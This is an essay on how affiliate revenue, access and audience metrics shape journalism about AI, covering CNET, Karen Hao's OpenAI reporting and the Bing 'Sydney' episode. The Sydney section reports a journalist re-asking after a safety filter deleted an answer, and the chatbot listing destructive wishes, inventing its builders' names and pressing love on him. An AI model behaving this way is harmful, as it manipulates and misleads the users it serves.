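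Ric Elias, the chief executive of Red Ventures, told *The New York Times* in 2021 that a "nonnegotiable line" protected CNET's journalism from the business side, and that its reporters could call his cell phone if there was ever a problem. In the same profile, quoted at length in *Red Ventures and its leadership style rankles some journalists* (Roush, 2021), some reporters at The Points Guy said Red Ventures had eroded an already weak wall between the site's advice and the credit card sales that paid for it.

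CNET soon came to resemble Red Ventures' other sites. Every morning at about nine, it published two articles on the day's mortgage rates, using the same template each time and including affiliate links for loans throughout. The articles came from its CNET Money section, which had hired Sarah Szczypinski in 2021 to write about personal finance and technology.

Szczypinski described her job at CNET in Futurism's *CNET Was Treating Staff Like Robots Long Before Publishing AI-Generated Articles*. In January 2022 she proposed interviewing people who had lost work because of the pandemic. Her editor asked her to cover Bank of America's cut in overdraft fees instead. The article appeared the next day with links to banks that paid CNET when a reader opened an account, and she resigned three days later. She was not a neutral witness, since she had also been fighting the company's insurer over disability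 pay, but her account is signed and specific.

### The AI-written articles

In November 2022, CNET Money began publishing explainers drafted by AI software the company had built. The byline read "CNET Money Staff", and readers learned about the software only if they hovered over the byline. Futurism exposed the practice in January 2023.

CNET then audited the 77 articles, which were about 1% of what the site had published in that time. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported corrections on 41 of them. Some errors were small, such as an incomplete company name, but others would have misled investors. The correction quoted in Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* covered, among other things, how often one-year certificates of deposit compound and the monthly payment on a car loan. CNET also admitted that a handful of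 articles contained sentences very close to other publishers' wording.

The editor in chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that human editors had outlined, expanded and reviewed every article. If so, they missed mistakes in more than half of the articles. CNET paused its use of the software.

Automation suits the affiliate business because many explainers earn too little to justify a day of a writer's time. But it may have saved less than the company hoped. Red Ventures had found in tests that the software wrote faster than people but that its drafts took much longer to edit. An anonymous person who attended an October 2022 meeting about the tests told The Verge that executives already knew the software plagiarized and made things up.

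In March 2023 Red Ventures laid off about 30 people at CNET, including much of the news team, and moved Guglielmo to a new job in charge of AI content strategy. In *CNET is doing big layoffs*, Sato quoted an executive's email announcing that CNET would focus on consumer technology, home and wellness, energy, broadband and personal finance. A current employee told Sato that the company could best make money from these sections.

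About 100 employees announced a union that May. Sato's *CNET staff are unionizing, citing editorial independence and use of AI tools* includes their full statement, which accused Red Ventures of having "gutted our news division and shut down science and culture coverage" and objected to "the blurring of editorial and monetization strategies". A union that wants a contract has reason to put its complaints strongly, but it is easy to check whether a site still has a science section.

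### Claims of pressure on reviews

The most serious accusation, and the hardest to check, is that CNET staff were pressured to change articles and reviews because of Red Ventures' dealings with advertisers. Several former employees described this pressure in The Verge's *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say*, published in February 2023. One, while reviewing a product from a company that did business with Red Ventures, understood a supervisor to be hinting that the review could affect a future promotion. Others said Red Ventures had asked journalists to work on advertisements for firms that CNET covered, including Volvo and the home security company Arlo.

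The Verge's sources were all anonymous, and some had lost their jobs. The Verge also competes with CNET for readers. Its article does not identify any review that was changed, so outsiders cannot compare a first draft with the published version. However, several sources told similar stories, and The Verge confirmed one smaller point itself. A CNET host had presented a video about a smart sprinkler that was an advertisement for its maker, Moen. The video's description did not disclose this until The Verge asked Red Ventures about it.

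Red Ventures did not answer the accusations in detail. It ignored The Verge's written questions, then offered a short statement about CNET's editorial integrity but would not attribute it to a named person. Publicly, it had offered Elias's 2021 promise and Guglielmo's claim that CNET gave "unbiased advice".

The claims about reviews, even if all true, are evidence about advertisers more than about affiliate links. They describe a cruder form of the favoritism that Reuter and Zitzewitz measured in fund magazines. The evidence that affiliate income changed which subjects CNET covered is better, because it includes a signed account, a company email and published articles. According to one anonymous employee, managers said "Don't cover this" when a subject had too little revenue potential.

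Red Ventures tried to sell CNET for at least $250 million, and some of the buyers it approached worried that the AI articles had damaged the site's reputation. Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024 for a little over $100 million, according to Axios' *Red Ventures sells CNET to Ziff Davis* (2024). That price isn't directly comparable to the $500 million Red Ventures paid in 2020, because Red Ventures had already sold GameSpot, Metacritic and other sites included in that purchase. Traffic and the advertising market had also declined. Red Ventures had reorganized the newsroom around affiliate revenue, but CNET still made most of its money from direct sales.

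### What this means for coverage of AI risk

Affiliate income probably affects which AI stories get written more than it affects what stories about risk say. An editor who chooses subjects by commission will order a comparison of paid chatbots before an article on how a model failed its safety tests. The tone of the safety article doesn't affect commissions, because the article doesn't sell anything, unless a company ends its affiliate contract with an outlet that criticizes it. In that case, the contract could influence coverage in the same way as a large advertiser's account.

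CNET lost much of its news staff and its science section just as AI was becoming a major subject. Testing whether the change of owner affected CNET's coverage would require counting its articles on AI risk before and after 2020 and comparing them with those of a similar site that kept its owner. Falling traffic could have led to the same cuts under any management.

In 2022 Red Ventures also led a $10.6 million investment in Rephrase.ai, which makes customized videos with AI. After the scandal, CNET began adding a note to its reporters' articles on AI saying that the publisher uses the technology itself.

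### Affiliate pages in search results

Other publishers did much the same. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of those in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimized for search, carried more affiliate marketing and showed signs of poorer writing. Spam sites climbed the rankings until the search engines pushed them down, and then others replaced them.

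Magazines made up 31% of the top-ranked sites, online shops another 31%, and "review farms" 16%, according to the summary of these results in *GEOHunter* (2026). However, Nieman Lab reported that even large publishers often don't test the products on their lists and rely on material such as Amazon customer reviews, many of them fake.

HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, complained that it had "virtually disappeared from Google Search results" as big publishers moved in. 404 Media's *Happy Affiliate Marketing Day to All Who Celebrate* reported that many of the sites that ranked above it had tested no purifiers. HouseFresh also relies on affiliate links, so it was losing to businesses of the same kind that spent less on testing.

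Bevendorff and colleagues measured which pages rank in search results, so their study doesn't show that commissions change a reviewer's opinion. Commissions may simply pay for the search optimization that raises a page's ranking. The study's searches were also all about shopping, and someone who searches for the dangers of AI gets different pages.

In *Dotdash Meredith Removes InStyle Article for Biossance Eye Cream*, BBB National Programs, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, said that content is advertising if an affiliate relationship influenced it. The publisher removed the article, which recommended the cream, and said that commercial interests did not influence its editorial work. Under that rule, a list of AI tools that included only tools whose makers pay would be an advertisement, whatever the writer thought of them.

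### The case for commissions

Wirecutter, the product review site owned by *The New York Times*, is the standard example of affiliate income done well. It employed about 120 journalists when CJR's *Under Review* (2023) described its 22,000-word guide to air purifiers, which had taken months to finish. Its writers and editors aren't told whether Wirecutter has a financial relationship with a product's maker, so that the knowledge can't sway them even subconsciously. The Verge, which also earns commissions, similarly keeps its reviewers from knowing how much particular links bring in.

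Honest reviews can also pay better. Paul Cunliffe, who advises publishers on affiliate income, said in 2025 that about 4% of readers across the industry click through, compared with something like 40% at Wirecutter. He attributed the difference to readers' trust in Wirecutter's thorough testing (Brooker, 2025, *Google AI Overviews ‘leading to affiliate revenue drop of 20-40%’*). In the invented chatbot example, a 4% click rate would bring in $2,000 and a 40% rate $20,000. Some of the gap in click rates must come from readers who visit Wirecutter because they have already decided to buy something.

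A publisher also earns a commission only when a reader acts on the advice, whereas an advertiser pays for attention. Even *Consumer Reports*, which refuses advertising, was an early user of affiliate links. Affiliate revenue can support reporting that earns no commission. The Strategist, *New York* magazine's shopping section, took in about $14 million in 2018, and some individual articles earned as much as a writer's salary.

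The Strategist also shows how the separation can weaken. An executive at its parent company called the boundary between its editors and its business staff "a transparent wall", and until 2021 its writers could see how much money their articles made. Will Tavlin, a former Strategist intern who wrote the *CJR* article, thought that more than 80% of the money came from Amazon, a figure The Strategist disputed. Tavlin also pointed out that publishers gain by making online shopping seem risky, because worried shoppers rely on buying guides.

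These rules protect product verdicts but don't stop an owner from moving reporters from news to shopping advice, which was the better-documented problem at CNET. The problem doesn't arise in the same way at Wirecutter, because readers don't go there for news.

### Falling commissions

Affiliate revenue depends on clicks, and Google's AI summaries now answer many shopping questions on the results page. Cunliffe said the summaries had cut visits to some buyers' guides and reviews by as much as half, and affiliate revenue "from 20-40% in some cases". Retailers had also lowered commission rates for publishers that sent them fewer buyers. These estimates come from one consultant speaking at an industry event, and they describe badly affected publishers.

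More recent figures from Ziff Davis show a similar pattern. Rijo reported that the company's articles had appeared in Google's AI answers about 2.7 billion times, close to ten times the number of clicks it received from Google search. This ratio does not measure lost sales, because an appearance is not equivalent to a click. But it illustrates the complaint in *Affiliate publishers are trying to put a price on AI influence* (Owen, 2026) that a review can now persuade someone to buy a product without the click that would have earned a commission.

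Publishers are looking for revenue elsewhere. Davies (2026) reports in *Social commerce edges past SEO at The Independent for the first time* that in September 2026 *The Independent* for the first time earned more from shopping links on social media than from those readers found through search. Wirecutter is selling sponsorships for its Hall of Fame, a list of 50 products it has recommended for at least six years in a row. The list has several sponsors, including financial companies, Guaglione (2026) reports in *Inside Wirecutter's push to diversify beyond affiliate revenue as AI reshapes discovery*. Sponsors pay regardless of what readers buy, which brings back the older problem of editors being reluctant to offend advertisers.

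*GEOHunter* examined a network that places articles for paying clients, and asked AI systems whether two of those clients were reliable. The systems cited an article from the network that defended the client in five of 25 answers about a stock-advisory firm and four of 25 about a face-mask company. In 19 of the answers about the stock-advisory firm, the systems still mentioned a penalty or other action by regulators.

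### Creators paid to promote AI

AI companies can also skip publishers and pay people with large followings online. *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) summarizes a February 2026 CNBC report that the two companies were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months. Other AI brands paid up to $100,000 for a single post. If a chatbot review with 100,000 readers earned $1,000 in commissions, a website would need 400 such reviews to earn $400,000, the low end of what Google and Microsoft paid. Some creators also got travel and early access to products, which reporters want too.

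Microsoft hired the influencer Alix Earle to promote its Copilot chatbot. Earle had 12.6 million followers on Instagram and TikTok and was best known for videos about getting ready to go out. In one video, she asked Copilot how to look younger. The caption called Copilot "my mentor & therapist" and included a hashtag marking the partnership. The video drew 15.4 million views on TikTok. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, said that influencers gave the company better value than traditional media but offered no figures (Forgash, 2025, *Microsoft bets on influencers like Alix Earle*).

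Whether people should use a chatbot as a therapist is a serious AI safety question, and many young people first encountered it as a joke in an advertisement. Earle labelled the video and never claimed to be a journalist, so this differs from a secretly softened review. But a creator who both makes the video and signs the contract cannot have an editorial firewall. The line between creators and journalists is also blurry. TBPN, the technology talk show that OpenAI bought in 2026, both interviewed executives and sold sponsorships.

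Some creators refuse to promote AI products. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote AI image generators, telling CNBC that he could not in good conscience promote a technology he expected to hurt ordinary people's ability to earn a living. Such refusals leave the paid posts to creators who are less worried about AI or need the money more, so sponsored videos would lean in AI's favor even if every creator in them were sincere.

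## Access to AI companies: Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI

Besides money, AI companies can offer reporters the access they want, meaning interviews with staff, visits to offices or a look at products before the public sees them. A company can easily grant access to one reporter and refuse it to another, and it doesn't have to explain why. Karen Hao, who has covered AI for most of a decade, has reported on OpenAI both with the company's help and without it.

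### The profile and its aftermath

OpenAI's founders had argued that AI might be the most dangerous invention in history. They set the company up as a nonprofit whose board had to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation that Readwise reproduces. Whether OpenAI kept to that plan was therefore a question about AI risk as well as business.

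Hao profiled OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* after spending three days at its office and doing nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators and outside experts. The Nation (2025) dates the profile to 2019, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) covered it as that week's news on 18 February 2020.

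The profile described a gap between OpenAI's public values and its conduct. Hao later said on Democracy Now! that the company praised transparency but was highly secretive, praised collaboration but was highly competitive, and professed to have no commercial intent though Microsoft had just invested $1 billion in it. She said OpenAI was "deeply unhappy" with the article and refused to talk to her for three years.

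When Hao began work on her book *Empire of AI* (2025), OpenAI at first agreed to take part. In *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), Creative Collaboration's copy of a Mashable interview, Hao says she told the company that she would bring a critical perspective and would let it answer her criticisms. She says they talked for almost six months before OpenAI pulled out. According to The Nation, OpenAI's communications team had invited her to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters and then withdrew the invitation.

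Hao can only guess at the reason for the reversal. She thinks she annoyed the company by emailing employees directly, and that OpenAI no longer needed her because other authors were also writing books about it. She also wondered whether the offer had ever been sincere. While she negotiated with the communications team, she held back from contacting people inside the company for months, and OpenAI gave her no interviews in that time.

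OpenAI's side comes mainly from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote on X shortly before publication that the company had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but did not name Hao. The post confirms that OpenAI chose among authors, but it doesn't show whether the three years of silence were a punishment, as Hao implies, or the ordinary caution of a company that expected another critical article.

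Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book, and she thinks that losing OpenAI's cooperation made her reporting more aggressive and the book stronger. In November 2025 she corrected a figure in it on water use. A larger worry is that other reporters, with less time and fewer contacts, may have seen what happened to her and written more gently, though nobody has measured this.

### What the reporter and the source each get

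The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales explained in 2003 why a reporter might write more gently about a company without being told to. A company's managers know things that outsiders don't, and a reporter who learns them first gains readers and standing. Managers prefer to confide in people who treat them well, so a reporter who wants more information has a reason to be kind in the current story. *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu, 2024), summarizing the argument, describes the incentive as implicit. Reporters may simply feel that they owe the company something.

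The trade can be written as a rough rule. A reporter gains by softening a story when

added risk that the source goes silent × value of what only that source can supply > damage to the reporter's reputation.

A reporter loses less when a company stops talking to her if former employees will describe the same events. Hao could write her book because so many people outside OpenAI's press office would talk. A reporter whom readers trust to be accurate has more to lose by softening a story. Competition can push a reporter in either direction, because a rival who prints the harsh version makes the soft one look foolish but also gives the company someone else to favor.

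Access to AI companies has probably become more valuable to reporters because the companies publish less. When Hao started covering AI, companies still released their data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and analyses of how the models performed. Now, she told Mashable, "all we get is just PR". That is an overstatement, since the companies still publish long documents on their safety tests, but reporters need someone inside to tell them what those documents leave out.

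Sources also want things other than praise. In Fortune's *Tech media misconceptions* (2012), written during a quarrel over whether technology bloggers were "influence peddlers", a reporter at the magazine said that everyone who breaks news gives and receives favors. Some sources want a listener, some like gossip, and others want to leak something that will damage a rival. Access can therefore also produce harsh coverage of a source's competitors, and the few companies that train leading AI models compete fiercely.

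### Reporters' ties and merger stories

Xu measured how much reporters' ties to companies affect what they write. The study covers *Wall Street Journal* and *Financial Times* articles on mergers and acquisitions involving American public companies from 1997 to 2016. Both newspapers covered 651 of the deals, for a total of 1,302 paired articles. The articles in each pair describe the same deal, so the quality of the deal can't explain why one is more favorable than the other.

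Xu counted a reporter as having a working relationship with the buying company if the reporter had written about it at least twice in the previous year. About 27% of the articles came from such reporters. Xu also recorded whether the reporter and the buyer's chief executive had attended the same university (about 2% of articles) and whether they followed each other on Twitter (fewer than 1%). Xu measured slant as the percentage of words in an article that a standard finance dictionary lists as negative.

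Reporters with a working relationship used about 37% fewer negative words than other reporters covering the same deal. Negative words make up about 1.4% of a typical merger story, so a 500-word article would have four or five instead of seven. The differences were 20% for a shared university and 59% for a Twitter connection, but Xu puts little weight on these because such ties were rare.

For comparison, Xu cites an earlier estimate by Gurun and Butler that a company spending $200,000 a month on advertising in a national newspaper gets coverage with about 36% less negative language. The *Journal* was also one of the two newspapers in which Reuter and Zitzewitz found no sign that fund advertisers got better treatment. A newspaper can evidently keep its advertisers away from its reporters and still print softer stories about companies its reporters know well, because an editorial firewall doesn't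 separate reporters from their sources.

Xu tested two of the more innocent explanations. One is that companies with something awkward to explain might court reporters more, so the relationship would result from the company's situation. To test this, Xu looked at deals announced within six months after a company's only connected reporter had left for a better job at another outlet, since such departures have little to do with the deals. The softening still appeared, but it was only a third to two-thirds as large as in the main comparison, and the test relied on just ten departures.

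Connected reporters' milder tone doesn't seem to come from better knowledge that a deal is sound. The buyer's shares rose about 1.6 percentage points more after a *Journal* article by a connected reporter, but the advantage disappeared within 40 trading days, so investors had probably overreacted to the tone. Connected reporters also quoted the chief executive more often, gave fewer numbers and used more vague words.

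Xu found no consistent link between slant and a reporter's years on the job or knowledge of the industry. Li's *The Hidden Face of the Media* (2015) examined 296,497 *Journal* articles and found that those by experienced and reputable reporters contained more information about companies' future earnings. An editor who wants well-informed coverage of an AI company could keep a specialist on AI for years and still have a colleague write the occasional story about the company the specialist knows best.

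The part of Xu's study closest to AI risk covers accounting fraud, where the news is bad from the start. In 378 articles about companies that American regulators had accused, about 5% of the words were negative. Working ties lowered that share by 0.79 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. The effect is proportionally smaller than for mergers, perhaps because an official accusation leaves a reporter less room for favorable coverage. AI risk is more like mergers in this respect, because reporters usually can't check whether a model will prove dangerous, just as they can't yet check whether a merger will pay off, and no regulator has settled the facts for them.

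Connected reporters were also 17% more likely than others to later work for companies in the industry they had ties to. Xu could not tell whether they had been trying to get these jobs or had just met more people who might hire them.

### Whom business reporters rely on

Call and co-authors at Arizona State University surveyed 462 American financial journalists, and a majority said that holding companies accountable was among the most important aims of their work. Klement, in *It really is the attention economy*, doubts that their choice of sources fits this aim. According to CXO Advisory's summary, 75% were very likely to talk to a company's media relations staff when writing about it, and 63% to use private contacts with its managers, but only 49% to consult the annual or quarterly reports that public companies must file with regulators. Companies that have never sold shares to the public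 don't file such reports, so reporters covering them lack one of the few sources that a press office can't shape at will.

Xu notes that the survey also found companies often retaliate after unfavorable articles. This indirectly supports Hao's account, since what she describes at OpenAI would be common behavior in other industries.

Dean Starkman, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, distinguishes between access reporting, which tells readers what powerful people say, and accountability reporting, which tells them what those people do. In *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), he argued that the American press published its toughest investigations of mortgage lenders between 2000 and 2003, and that from 2004 to 2006, when lending was at its worst, it mostly printed useful stories for consumers and investors.

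Starkman blames shrinking newsrooms as much as timid reporters. He told ProMarket that the *Los Angeles Times* had more than 1,200 reporters in the mid-2000s and fewer than half as many when he joined it in 2014. Access reporting is faster and provokes less conflict, so reporters fall back on it when their editors want more stories from fewer people. In a 2015 lecture reproduced in Chicago Booth's *Why a Strong Economy Needs a Strong Press*, Zingales compared investigative journalism to haute couture, which brings a fashion house prestige but loses money, and which the house drops first when cash runs short.

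Falling traffic and advertising income should push technology publishers toward access reporting even if no AI company pressures them. An article that relays a company's description of its safety tests takes a few hours, while finding out whether the company ran the tests it promised, and what it did about the results, can take months. Starkman agreed with his interviewer that most business journalism is now access reporting, but he had no count to support this.

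However, a reporter with access to a company can still do accountability reporting. OpenAI let Hao into its office for three days, and she used the visit to compare what the company said with what it did.

### Briefings, interviews and insiders

Reporters get information from AI companies in several ways, each giving the company a different amount of control. The company has the most control in a press briefing, where it chooses the reporters, the speakers and the day. Reporters often attend under an embargo, agreeing to publish nothing before a set time in return for early information. This gives them time to read a long technical document, but it also means that many outlets publish the company's account at the same time, often before outside researchers have been able to test the model. Companies have even held briefings about models they were withholding from release.

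Early product tests work in a similar way. A reviewer who has had a model for a few days can say whether it writes well or makes mistakes in arithmetic. Finding out whether it could help someone attack a power grid takes specialists and weeks of work, so early reviews cover a model's usefulness much more thoroughly than its dangers.

In an exclusive interview, the reporter can at least argue with the source. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, the interviewer and Brockman discussed a new model, Astra, and OpenAI's commitment to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They also debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Stratechery depends on subscriptions, so its readers may well be paying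 for that kind of challenge. Still, the interviewer could only dispute Brockman's claims and could not check them against the company's records during the conversation.

Companies have the least control over employees who talk without permission. Many people who spoke to Hao for the 2020 profile insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models.

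Readers can't easily tell from such a report how many people "many" means, or whether they work on the models in question. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. But an employee who talks without permission risks losing their job, so the report is better evidence of sincere alarm than a statement from the communications team.

Hao's own reporting suggests that the alarm is sincere. Like many skeptics, she had assumed that talk of AI destroying humanity was a way to make products sound powerful. After speaking to people at OpenAI, she concluded that some of them meant it. Their voices, she said, "were quivering with that fear". She attributes some of this fear to an insular community whose members talk mostly to each other, and sincere forecasts can still be wrong. But their sincerity is a reason not to treat every warning from inside an AI company as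 marketing, and Hao could learn of it only by talking to insiders at length.

### Two books on one company

Journalists who defend access reply that it often produces critical stories, and two books about OpenAI offer a good test. Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, wrote *The Optimist* with the company's participation, while Hao wrote *Empire of AI* without it. Transformer's *Book Review* compared the two and found that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. Both books describe Altman lying to members of OpenAI's board, which fired him in November 2023 and soon had to take him back.

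One of Hagey's revelations was about safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt in which Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. OpenAI had little reason to want this printed, but Hagey printed it even though the company had participated.

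The books differ more in their judgments than in their facts. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* found that Hagey attributed some of Altman's behavior to a dislike of conflict and to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast, while Hao was less forgiving. This is roughly what one would expect from Xu's results, in which connected reporters covered the same deals as everyone else but described them more gently. But the selection problem applies here too, since OpenAI knew Hao's earlier work when it turned her down and may have accepted Hagey because it expected a more sympathetic author. Two books are too few to tell whether OpenAI's cooperation made Hagey more sympathetic or whether she got it because she already was.

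Much of the strongest material on OpenAI has come from people who had fallen out with its leaders. The 2026 *New Yorker* investigation drew on memos by co-founder Ilya Sutskever, one of which lists Altman's patterns of behavior, starting with "Lying", according to Tech Brew. Dario Amodei, who left to start Anthropic, had written in private notes that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Because Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, there is reason to check his notes against other evidence. They are consistent with the board members' experience in Hagey's book and the executives' complaints in Hao's.

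## Engagement: the Bing chatbot "Sydney" and headlines about misbehaving AI

Newsrooms measure clicks, reading time and shares, so readers' responses to one story influence later ones. Critics of AI coverage often argue that these metrics reward frightening stories about chatbots and so lead newsrooms to publish more of them. The best-known example is the coverage of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in 2023.

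### Ten days in February

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, with a chat feature that ran on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft (2023) suggested asking it to plan an anniversary trip from London or to work out whether an Ikea loveseat would fit into a Honda Odyssey. Only a small group of testers, including technology writers, could use it at first.

One of them was Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*. The next day, in *Bing (Yes, Bing) Just Made Search Interesting Again* (2023), he compared his awe to the awe he felt when he first used Google. Newser quoted him as saying that he was making Bing his default search engine, and as warning against "fixating on the areas where these tools fall short".

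Other testers soon found such areas, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, collected examples. Bing had made up financial figures when comparing companies. It had also told a Reddit user that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, and then confirmed that the current date was 12 February 2023.

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) describes a two-hour conversation that Roose had with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. He started with its name and rules. His fifteenth message brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide, and he asked what the chatbot's was like. It replied that it didn't think it had anything to repress. Roose suggested some wishes a shadow self might have, such as changing its rules, and asked the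 chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". It wrote that what followed was "just an experiment" and gave a long list of wishes, including "I want to be alive".

Roose then asked which destructive acts the chatbot's shadow self would enjoy. Microsoft's safety filter deleted the answer, so he asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical. This time he got a list that included deleting Bing's data and tricking users into breaking the law. When the chatbot asked to change the subject, he urged it "as a friend" to keep going, and it called him pushy and manipulative.

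They made up, and Roose told it that he trusted and liked it. The chatbot offered to tell him a secret, and he asked to hear it. In reply to his 44th message, it wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. For much of the next hour it kept returning to the subject, although he tried to talk about films and programming languages. It told him that he and his wife didn't love each other. When he asked for help choosing a garden rake, it helped him and then started writing about love again.

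The *Times* published the column on 16 February with the whole transcript and put the story on its front page, as Mollman (2023) noted in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Prakash (2023) also described a *Washington Post* exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when it learned it was talking to a journalist. Newser observed that the test version came out to "rave reviews" and that a "slew" of articles by people who found it disturbing followed a week later.

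Microsoft already knew that long conversations caused trouble. Its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were a thumbs up, but that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft expected most users never to see such replies, because they took a lot of prompting. On 17 February, the day after Roose's column, it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

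Under that limit, Roose's session would have ended when he asked to see the chatbot's rules, ten messages before he brought up Jung. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Roose before the column appeared that the company might try limiting the length of conversations. The column probably led Microsoft to impose the limit sooner, and perhaps to make it stricter, but it wasn't the only cause. Microsoft had raised the limit to 20 exchanges per session by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

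### What the transcript supports

Roose got the dark fantasies by asking for them repeatedly. A language model produces text that is likely to follow what came before, so a conversation about hidden desires is likely to lead it to describe some. McGregor (2023) explained the exchange in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* by comparing the chatbot to an improvising actor, who builds on whatever the other player offers.

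A less famous part of the transcript fits this explanation well. Roose asked for the names of the people who had built the chatbot, and it invented Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, with hobbies and funny stories. When Roose pointed out that the companies' websites didn't list them, the chatbot replied that these were the names its builders used when chatting with it. A reader who has seen this exchange has little reason to treat the chatbot's statement "I want to be alive" as a report of a real wish.

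The declarations of love are better evidence of a fault. Roose exaggerated when he wrote that the first one came "out of nowhere", since he had just told the chatbot he liked it and asked it for a secret. But he then tried many times to change the subject, and the chatbot kept telling him that he should be with it instead of his wife. A search engine that did this to a lonely or unstable person could do real harm, whether or not the software felt anything.

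One conversation can show that a system can behave a certain way, but not how often it does. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce other people's strange exchanges by copying their prompts, but this never seemed to work. He eventually got similar results by asking the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Microsoft's figures suggest that few testers had conversations long enough to cause trouble, though only the company could see those figures.

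Roose was careful to tell readers that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, that it could not carry out any of its fantasies, and that it was not sentient. He also concluded that the biggest problem with such systems might no longer be their factual errors but their influence on users, a reasonable hypothesis that researchers could test. But two hours with one chatbot could not support his "foreboding feeling" that AI had crossed a threshold.

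Reviewers changed their minds because they had first tested Bing as a search tool. Roose wrote that he and most other journalists had initially encountered a helpful, sometimes inaccurate assistant. Early access had let them try the tasks Microsoft wanted to advertise, and Sydney appeared only when people began chatting instead of searching. Thompson changed his mind too, but with less alarm. One day he treated the *Avatar* exchange as another factual error, and the next he wrote that "the entire focus on facts" missed the point. He found Sydney gripping and wanted to buy a version without restrictions. Roose's praise and his alarm both rested on brief personal impressions, and the *Times* published both within nine days.

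### How newsrooms use metrics

Software such as Chartbeat shows editors how many people are reading each article at that moment, where they came from and how long they stay. For *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), the sociologist Caitlin Petre studied Chartbeat itself and watched journalists work with these numbers at the blog company Gawker Media and *The New York Times*. Gawker displayed traffic figures on screens in its office and paid bonuses for traffic growth. During her research, the *Times* showed the figures to editors, who used them selectively, but kept them from most reporters.

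Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020) compared a news site in New York with one in Paris that used similar software to track its traffic. Writers in New York mostly left the figures to their editors. Writers in Paris criticized the pursuit of clicks but followed their own numbers closely, partly because they took a large audience as a sign that their work mattered to the public.

The two studies looked closely at a few newsrooms in the 2010s, so they can't show how common either pattern is now. They show that the same dashboard can have different effects, depending on who sees it and whether anyone's pay depends on it. Neither study establishes that metrics led the *Times* to run the Sydney column. Editors chose to put it on the printed front page, which doesn't generate clicks.

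Metrics may influence headlines more than they influence the choice of stories. An editor can give the same article several headlines, show them to different visitors at random, and keep the one that draws the most clicks. This can favor alarming headlines even if no editor has asked for them.

### Negative words and clicks

Upworthy, a site known for uplifting stories that people shared on social media, tested its headlines this way for years. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 22,743 of its randomized trials, covering about 105,000 versions of news stories that received about 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million showings. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which reduces the risk that they tried many analyses and reported only the striking ones.

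The study counted the positive and negative words in each headline and compared different headlines that Upworthy had randomly shown to visitors for the same story. This avoids the selection problem, since any real difference in clicks must come from the headlines, not the subject.

For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% relative to the original rate, and positive words lowered it. Across the whole archive, about 1.54% of showings led to a click, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.58%, or roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 showings. A story with 100,000 readers would gain 2,300 more, worth $23 at the $10 per thousand views used in earlier examples.

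This gain is far too small to make an editor rewrite a story. But changing a word takes almost no effort, and an outlet that tests every headline gets that gain thousands of times a year. Upworthy's writers hadn't fully exploited it, since their headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

The result may not carry over to AI news. Upworthy's readers had come for uplifting stories, often through social media, and a negative word may have stood out more there than in a newspaper. The trials date from the mid-2010s. They compared different headlines for the same story, so they don't show whether a story about AI risk attracts more readers than one about a new AI product. The trials also randomized which headline each reader saw but not the words the writers chose, so a headline with more negative words may also have been more specific or surprising.

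Robertson and colleagues also found that sad words increased clicks, while words associated with fear slightly reduced them. If that held for AI news, headlines about catastrophe would get fewer clicks than headlines about people harmed by chatbots. The study is therefore good evidence that negative wording attracts some extra clicks, but much weaker evidence that frightening wording does.

### The blackmail test

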